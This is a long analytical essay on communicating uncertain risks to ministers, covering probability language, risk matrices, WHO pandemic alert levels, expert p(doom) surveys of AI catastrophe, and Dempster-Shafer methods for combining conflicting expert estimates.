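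Readers who confuse confidence with probability can make two opposite mistakes. One is to read "low confidence" as "unlikely". The IPCC's 2021 report expressed low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones because old records are too poor to show whether it has changed, but a hurried reader could conclude that it probably hasn't. The report also expressed low confidence in a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but added that such a rise "cannot be ruled out" because scientists understand ice sheets poorly. A coastal planner who takes "low confidence" to mean "very unlikely" could build a sea wall too low. The other mistake is to hear "we have high confidence that the risk is small" as a statement that something is highly probable. This mistake is obvious in writing but easy to make when listening to a briefing.

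The Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University, the rule arose because senior readers complained that assessments combining the two confused them, and in 2013 a senior official ordered the two to be separated in the President's daily briefing. The 2015 directive extended the rule to every agency. The confusion continued, partly because agencies differed over what confidence should measure and many analysts seemed to default to "moderate".

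NIU's paper also raises the deeper objection that a probability and the confidence in it rest largely on the same evidence. In one of its examples, an analyst writes that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, then declares low confidence in this judgement. This makes no sense, because poor evidence can't justify a probability as high as 97%. If the evidence is poor, the probability should be closer to what the analyst would have said without it.

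The objection has less force for rare disasters. Most new technologies cause no catastrophe, so an adviser with little evidence about this one may sensibly start from a low probability and still have low confidence in it. Confidence matters most here because a tiny probability could rise many times over, while one of 50% can at most double. Dropping the distinction between probability and confidence, an option discussed in NIU's paper, would leave the minister without the most important information about such a risk, which is how little confidence the adviser has in the low figure.

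A minister can act on a plain account of the evidence but not on the label "low confidence", so the adviser can leave the label out. With invented figures, the adviser might write: "We estimate a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that an attack with this model will kill more than 1,000 people in the next year. The estimate comes from six specialists, and nobody has yet run a trial with novices. A trial would take four months and could raise the estimate to 1 in 50." This tells the minister where the number comes from and how she could get a better one. An adviser who cannot defend even a rough number needs other methods, such as ranges or scenarios.

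### What readers do with words and numbers

David Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms as officially defined. They gave 223 volunteers in the United States sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, for both high and low probabilities. Their views on climate change also affected their answers. Printing the range beside the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought answers closer to the official meaning, regardless of the volunteers' politics.

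Budescu and other colleagues (2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. Everywhere, readers' estimates shifted towards the middle, and printing the numbers helped. Numbers also brought readers in different languages into closer agreement, which matters to any organisation that writes for many governments. But the participants were mostly members of the public, and officials who read such reports every week may do better.

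Even experienced professionals disagree about what probability words mean. In Kent's time, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials in policy offices for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. They broadly agreed about "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed about much else, and the policy officials consistently gave the same terms lower probabilities than the analysts did. A warning could therefore seem weaker to the officials who had to act on it than to the analysts who wrote it. The Institute of Medicine describes a similar disagreement among senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, who were asked what "likely" means when a substance may cause cancer. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some would have called a risk "likely" that others called "not likely".

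Words for probability may be unnecessary when numbers are given. David Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2021) tested this on 1,202 people, who saw probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. Numbers alone and the combination both worked better than words alone. Readers given numbers told low probabilities from high ones more reliably and were less likely to answer "50%" when they meant that they had no idea. Adding words to the numbers brought no further gain, so an adviser can keep a phrase such as "highly unlikely" as long as the number is there too.

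Lack of certainty is a poor reason to state a probability in words rather than numbers. An adviser who writes "unlikely" has still made an estimate, but the reader can't tell what it is. If "12.4%" is too precise, she can write "between 5% and 20%". The usual objection to numbers is that they imply knowledge nobody has. The 2007 note on Iraq gives this as the reason for avoiding percentages, and James Mattis, later the US defence secretary, wrote that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action.

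The objection that officials handle numerical probabilities badly seems to apply more to advisers writing a briefing than to ministers reading it. In experiments by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017), US national security professionals judged proposals for risky actions in invented scenarios. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to approve the action, and more willing to wait for more information, than those who read them in words. This contradicts the fear that precise figures make decision-makers reckless. But when the professionals had to produce estimates themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest forecasters. Advisers would therefore do well to have someone check their forecasting record.

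The experiment's findings do not apply directly to technology. The risky action in the experiment was something like a military operation, and caution meant not acting. With a dangerous AI model, a cautious minister might either hold off on restricting the model or refuse to let it spread, and nobody has shown which choice becomes more likely when the minister is given a number.

Using numbers also exposes disagreements that people then have to deal with. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical case said as little as 30% or 40%. Friedman reports that Obama complained of getting "not more certainty but more confusion". But the disagreement was real, and in 1951 a single phrase had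 hidden one just as large. Obama's advisers lacked an agreed way to combine their estimates or to identify which piece of evidence divided them.

### Severity and the risk matrix

Readers who are given no probability will infer one from how worried the expert seems. In October 2005, when governments feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, researchers asked two groups for the chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%. A group of technology experts, who had followed the alarm as outsiders, gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the outsiders saw great concern and assumed a high probability. The public health experts were concerned mainly about severity, because they expected the virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected. Anyone who had heard "10%" would have expected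 no pandemic, but when none came, someone who had inferred 70% could accuse the experts of alarmism.

An adviser can avoid this by stating severity separately, in units the minister can compare. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats it as the better guide for frontier AI. Many governments and companies plot probability and severity on a grid called a risk matrix. The UK government's National Risk Register, published to help emergency planners prepare, uses five levels of likelihood and five of impact. It plots each hazard as a point on the grid, based on a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that excludes highly unlikely variants.

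A risk matrix fits on one page and keeps probability and severity separate, which explains its popularity. But it can rank risks in the wrong order, as Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, because halving the probability while doubling the severity leaves their product unchanged. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so their edges cannot follow that curve. Some risks in a lower-rated cell will therefore have a larger expected loss than some in a higher-rated one.

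A four-cell grid is enough to show this. Suppose probability is "high" above 50% and severity is "high" above 500 deaths, and a hazard is a low risk if neither is high and a medium risk if one is.

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 150 | Medium | 90 |
| B | 40% | 350 | Low | 140 |
| C | 15% | 600 | Medium | 90 |

The matrix puts B last, although it has the largest expected loss. In all three cases the deadlier hazard is less probable, and Cox showed that in such cases a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. This pattern is common because small accidents happen more often than large ones.

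Finer grids reduce such errors but don't remove them. In the UK register, one level of likelihood runs from 1% to 5% and one level of impact from about 200 to 1,000 deaths, so two hazards in the same cell can differ in expected loss by a factor of about 25. The top impact level is worse because it has no upper limit. A disaster that kills 1,500 people and one that kills 50 million both score five out of five for deaths. For a technology whose worst outcomes could be very large, the matrix discards the information that the previous calculations depended on. A minister can still use it to see what her officials are worried about, but she needs the underlying estimates of likelihood and impact to divide a budget.

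### Alert levels and the 2009 influenza pandemic

Some agencies combine probability, severity and confidence into a single alert level. This saves time in an emergency if everybody knows what the level measures, but in 2009 many people did not.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2009 scale for influenza pandemics had six phases. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was causing sustained outbreaks in communities, phase 5 that it was doing so in at least two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 that it was also doing so in another region. The definitions did not mention how ill the virus made people, so a mild virus that spread around the world would have met the geographical test for phase 6, just as a deadly one would.

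A new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009. WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April, then moved to pandemic phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 on 29 April. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries and 144 deaths, it declared phase 6, the highest level. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, described the pandemic that day as moderate in severity, but the headline was the move to phase 6, and most readers mistook the phases for a scale of danger.

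WHO had reasons to measure spread. Laboratories can confirm within weeks that a virus has reached a new continent, but severity is hard to judge early because hospitals see the sickest patients first and many mild cases go uncounted. One early analysis of the outbreak in Mexico estimated that the virus killed about 0.4% of the people it infected, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 1.8%. Later in the year, an analysis of American data put deaths at about 0.05% of those who fell ill. WHO could not have known in April which estimate was closer to the truth. It could have published a severity estimate with a range alongside each phase, and narrowed the range as data came in.

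The phases had consequences because some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010. Critics accused WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic to suit vaccine manufacturers. They pointed out that in May 2009 WHO had withdrawn a web page that described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO replied, correctly, that severity had never been part of the formal definition, but in doing so it admitted that its website had misdescribed the scale.

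An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the episode and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but criticised WHO for lacking a consistent and understandable measure of severity and for failing to clear up confusion about what "pandemic" meant. The committee called the phases needlessly complex and recommended using fewer of them and adding a way to assess severity. Its conclusion that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic attracted less attention than the dispute over the mild one that had just occurred.

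How mild the 2009 influenza pandemic was depends on whether severity is measured in deaths or in years of life lost. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010. A later study, which tried to include untested people, estimated about 284,000 deaths in the first year (range roughly 150,000 to 575,000), which is comparable with an ordinary influenza season. But seasonal influenza mostly kills old people, whereas about 80% of the pandemic deaths were among people younger than 65. The pandemic therefore took many more years of life than an adviser would convey by reporting only the death toll.

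In 2013 WHO reduced its six pandemic phases to four: a period between pandemics, an alert, the pandemic and a transition back. It also told governments to base their measures on their own assessment of the risk instead of waiting for the global phase to change. In 2017 it published a method for assessing severity by three separate indicators: how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much it burdens health services and society. With separate indicators, a government can see whether it faces many mild cases or fewer severe ones, which call for different preparations.

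The wider alarm system, under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, kept a single level for longer. An event either was a "public health emergency of international concern" or was not. WHO declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, yet many governments did little until 11 March, when Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic. They had waited for a level that did not exist, since the word "pandemic" then had no legal force under the regulations. This was a different mistake from the one in 2009, when governments had read too much into the top level of a scale.

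In 2024, member states added a second tier, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected it. It is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that exceeds what health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten substantial social or economic disruption and require a coordinated response from governments. H1N1 would have met the test of spread in June 2009, but WHO would have had to argue about the strain on hospitals before raising the level. The negotiators dropped a proposal for a lower tier of early warning. They also didn't define "high risk" with a number, so two members of the committee that advises on a declaration could agree that the risk is high while one means 20% and the other means 80%.

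## What to report when no probability can be defended

People who work on AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The answers range from 0% to 100%, and nobody can check them against past cases. P(doom) is therefore a good test case for what an adviser should tell a minister when the adviser can't defend any number.

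The best-known attempt to get careful answers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events over short periods. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

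The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, with a quarter of superforecasters at 1% or more and another quarter close to zero. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument.

Later surveys asked about other harms and other periods. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Researchers polled 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its standing panel in May and June 2026 and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

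| Who answered | Harm and period | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| FRI's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| International experts, 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 separate risks |
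| FRI's experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |

A journalist could take either 2% or 62% from FRI's 2026 panel and truthfully call it the experts' estimate of an AI disaster. Individual researchers add to the confusion by giving estimates with different deadlines and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 one researcher publicly put the chance of extinction above 10% and another reportedly put it at 70%. But much of the disagreement is real. The tournament's participants all answered the same question, and the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was still at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates.

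### The argument for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. Their premise is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who restricts the open release of AI models therefore owes an explanation to the people who would have used them. If her reason is a probability, the forecaster has to supply that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could appeal to past cases, a theory or a track record, but that none of these can justify a probability of extinction through AI.

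An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different reasonable choice might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Tokson's method of finding a precedent for each step of the scenario is an answer to this objection, though using a precedent such as invasive species still takes a lot of judgement.

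A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, some forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain performs and when machines will match it. Even if they got the date right, they would not know whether people could control those machines.

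A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory to work from can still ask to be trusted because of her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor test this idea with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, when he says "1%" even if the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G misstates the probability of only about one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. F is the better forecaster, but luck affects their scores far more than this difference does.

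G's floor is ε, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage is of order ε². Detecting it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or about a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the advantage is of order ε³, and detecting it takes about a trillion forecasts.

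These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. An examiner could also look only at the events that G puts at 1%. If G were right, about ten in 1,000 of these would happen, but only about five would. So an examiner can use a forecaster's record to detect exaggeration of small risks, provided it covers many similar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction through AI, but mainly because there is no such reference class for it.

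They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. This selection effect is plausible, and FRI's rewards could not correct it. They add that the logarithmic score encourages high answers, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers possible, which may be well above the median. This is a weak objection to a number meant for policy, because the cost-loss rule requires the mean.

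### Decisions without a stated number

A minister who receives no probability still has to decide. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $1,000 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the measure is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 0.2%. If she rejects it as too expensive, she is acting as though the probability were lower than that, but nobody can examine her estimate because she never wrote it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management in general can't avoid rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

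Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. They would reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but someone still has to judge whether the probability exceeds that higher threshold. The argument also carries little weight against measures that restrict nobody, such as funding better tests.

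An adviser who cannot defend a probability can report a threshold instead, such as "This measure is worth its cost if you think the chance of the harm is above 1 in 500." She can defend that threshold using the cost of the measure and the size of the loss. The minister then has to judge only whether the chance is above or below 1 in 500, and can publish the reasons for that judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that shorter-term forecasts about AI can be scored, and they recommend forecasting what AI systems will be able to do and how they will affect the economy. Forecasters have since answered enough of these questions to learn something about their own errors. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according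 to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

That result is weaker than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems and the model had solved five. But other forecasts erred in the same direction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), scored 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament and reports that participants, "especially superforecasters", had underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert and median superforecaster expected AI to manage software tasks of about three and a half hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes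 that one model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May.

At least one group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by 20 percentage points.

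A person can be wrong about the speed of AI progress and right about extinction, so this evidence does not show that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low. It does matter for estimates that depend on speed. FRI's 2026 panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepted both figures, treated them as the only possibilities and gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance would estimate 4% overall. If better-than-expected results persuaded her to raise that chance to one in two, her estimate would rise to 6%. An adviser can explain an update like this and check it later, even if she cannot defend the 2% and the 10%.

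### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the problem is asking only for a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

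He explains Belief and Plausibility with the example of someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She has seen a star on one of the six faces, so her Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Her evidence rules out a star on two faces, which leaves four that could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between the two, 3/6, represents her ignorance. If someone insists on a probability, she might assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones and answer 1/3.

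Lohn would have experts on AI give a triplet of numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N) and their ignorance (I). Belief is then C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability from the evidence alone, ignoring I:

p = C / (C + N).

Suppose one expert's triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another's is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Both imply a probability of 25%, since 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) and 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) both equal 0.25. But the first expert's Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. He claims to understand the danger as well as a gambler understands a fair die, so more research would waste money and the minister should decide now whether a 25% risk justifies protection. The second expert has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. She has hardly any evidence either way, and one good study could change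 her estimate to almost any value. The minister should pay for that study and, until it is finished, prefer protection that can be cancelled.

The second expert's 25% also depends on an arbitrary choice of formula. If she divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, instead of leaving it out, her probability would be about 50%. When an estimate comes almost entirely from a convention for handling ignorance, telling the minister how little the expert knows is more important than giving her the estimate.

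The triplets can also help locate a disagreement. In a follow-up to the tournament, FRI compared a group of sceptics, who put the risk of extinction through AI at 0.1%, with a concerned group, who put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief of 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. They would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts this, because the groups' stated reasons suggest that they differed on both, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

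A newly invented danger, with no evidence for or against it, has a Plausibility of 100%. A minister who hears that a catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" will probably think it almost certain, so the term could mislead her more than a verbal scale does. Lohn's practical advice avoids this problem. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

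### Combining experts who contradict each other

A minister usually hears from several experts, and Belief becomes less reliable when an analyst combines their answers. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on how the analyst treats conflict, which is the share of the experts' combined evidence that points to incompatible outcomes. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining evidence, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

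| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two statements can give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Experts on AI mostly read the same papers, and an analyst who combines their statements with either rule counts those papers twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, when experts share evidence. It puts the combined Belief of the two 30%-reliable experts at about 5%.

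Lohn concedes that some combinations are paradoxical and cites Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who gave the best-known example. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The only diagnosis both consider possible is the tumour, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, which Dempster's rule discards. The rule then divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the combined Belief in a tumour is 100%, although both doctors thought one very unlikely.

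This could easily happen with AI. Suppose one adviser is 99% sure that a new model is harmless and another is 99% sure that it will escape human control, while both give a major cyberattack 1%. Under Dempster's rule, the combined Belief in a cyberattack would be 100%, so a minister relying on it would prepare for an attack that both advisers consider unlikely. Yager's rule gives the attack a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is at least an accurate description of two experts who contradict each other.

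The absurdity comes from taking each expert's zero literally. If each had infallible evidence against the other's view, the cyberattack would be the only possibility left, and ordinary probability theory would give the same answer. Treating each expert as 90% reliable removes the paradox, and Dempster's rule then gives "harmless" and "escapes control" a Belief of about 47% each and the cyberattack about 1%. An analyst who uses these rules therefore has to decide how far to trust each expert, and that judgement can affect the result more than anything the experts said. When two experts disagree this sharply, the minister would learn more from hearing both of them than from any combined figure.

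### Ranges

An adviser who cannot defend a single probability may be able to defend a range, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. The adviser treats every value between, say, 0.1% and 10% as consistent with the evidence and does not claim that any one is best. The minister can then compare the range with the threshold for each measure. Suppose again that the loss is $1,000 billion and that each of three measures would halve it.

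| Cost of the measure | Worth its cost if the probability is above | Verdict with a range of 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 billion | 0.05% | Adopt |
| $10 billion | 2% | Undecided |
| $100 billion | 20% | Reject |

The range is enough to settle two of the three decisions, even though its ends differ by a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates. They also require these policies to do more good than harm if the risk is negligible, which would exclude the $0.25 billion measure unless it had other benefits.

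For the $10 billion measure, the minister needs a further rule. Some decision theorists say she should judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. At 10%, doing nothing costs $100 billion on average and adopting the measure costs $60 billion, so she should adopt it. But this rule gives great power to whoever sets the top of the range, since one alarmed expert could reverse the decision by raising it from 1% to 10%.

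An adviser who reports a range should explain where its ends came from. The full range of answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 0% to 100%, which excludes nothing. The range covering the middle half of the answers is more useful, but it will also be narrow if the experts share a bias. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI language models the question from that survey. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far smaller spread than among human experts. The models probably agree because they learned from much the same text, so a minister should not take their agreement as evidence that the risk is near 10%.

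### Scenarios

A range can be given only for a harm that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that with frontier AI the larger problem is harms nobody has imagined. They warn against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

Their model is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate what they would lose from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers in a specific scenario. One version describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the weight of the explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack has ever happened, but insurers can estimate their losses reasonably well because they know which buildings and employees they cover.

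Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write similar stories about AI, such as one in which a terrorist uses a model to develop a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, people whose job is to price risks, would estimate each story's probability and losses, and revise those estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story, and then write another. Separating the writers from the underwriters matters because people who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

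The underwriters would have no claims data for AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to their probabilities as much as to anyone else's. Each added detail also makes a story less probable, but readers tend to find a detailed story more believable. The probability of one story says little about the total risk, because many unlikely stories can add up and the total also includes disasters nobody has imagined. The loss estimates are more useful. A health ministry can work out whether its hospitals could treat 5,000 people exposed to a nerve agent, even if it doesn't know how likely the attack is.

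### Estimates smaller than the chance of a mistake

Sometimes an adviser receives a precise and very small probability, together with an argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

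P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, she still thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to her overall estimate, making it about a thousand times the report's. Refining the same argument cannot bring her estimate below one in a million.

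A 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a flaw is a low estimate. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out or its calculation contains a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

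*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. For that to be the actual risk, the chance of an error in the argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given the error, would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody's reasoning is that reliable. The collider may well be perfectly safe, but the figure doesn't measure how safe it is.

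Allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. Likewise, it lowers an estimate of 99.9%. An error term of one in a million would barely change the tournament's 3%. The harder problem is that P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is wrong, is itself a guess. As Narayanan and Kapoor stress, no model can be used to estimate what the risk would be if that model were wrong. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, because both would have to fail before the reassurance was worthless.

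### Choosing a form for the decision

A minister considering a new AI model may face several decisions in the same week, and no single form of report will suit them all. To decide on a temporary limit on who may use the model, she needs a range and the threshold at which the limit becomes worthwhile. To decide whether to fund a trial with novices, she needs to know how strong the evidence is on each side and how much is missing. Hospitals planning for an attack need a scenario with casualty numbers. If the developer assures her that the chance of disaster is one in a million, she should ask how likely the argument is to be wrong and whether anyone has reached the same answer by a different method.

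A single probability is still the best thing to report when forecasters have a track record on similar questions, such as how well next year's models will do on a particular test. It can also help policymakers decide how fast to prepare, as long as the adviser corrects for the tendency of past forecasts to be too low.

A permanent ban on a type of model is the hardest case, because it gives up a lot and the probability that would justify it will often fall inside any honest range of estimates. The adviser should then say that the evidence does not settle whether to impose the ban, and that the choice depends on how much the minister is willing to give up to avoid the worst outcome. If the minister asks for a p(doom) anyway, the adviser can give her the tournament's two medians with their quartiles, the harm and the date they refer to, and the fact that the two groups still disagreed after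 months of argument.

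## How policymakers respond to stated uncertainty

Understanding a message, trusting its source, changing one's estimate and acting are separate responses, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the others. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the chance of a major attack using a new AI model this year is between 0.1% and 10%. The minister may understand the range and trust the adviser but keep her original estimate. Or she may revise her estimate but do nothing because no money is left in the budget.

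Advisers often leave out uncertainty for fear of losing trust, though giving a numerical range seems to reduce trust less than they fear. Experiments with officials point to other problems, namely that many hold on to their existing views and pay little attention to the quality of the evidence.

### How far officials change their estimates

A careful reader gives a precise study more weight than an imprecise one. In the standard model,

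new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate), with k = a²/(a² + b²),

where a is the margin of error of the old estimate and b is that of the study. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, give or take 1, and a study finds 5. If the study's margin is also 1, k is 0.5 and the official should move to 4. If the study's margin is 3, k is 0.1 and she should move only to 3.2. Someone who moves about equally far in both cases shows variance neglect, which means paying too little attention to how precise a result is.

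Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for this bias in 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on enrolment. They then saw two invented study results, one of them well above or below what they expected. The results came with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none. Participants then assigned the probabilities again.

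Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did. They were also more confident in their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes. Across the whole sample, people gave good news more weight than bad. The difference in k was about 0.17 in one analysis. When Vivalt and Coville kept only answers with k between 0 and 1, it fell to about 0.08, which could be due to chance.

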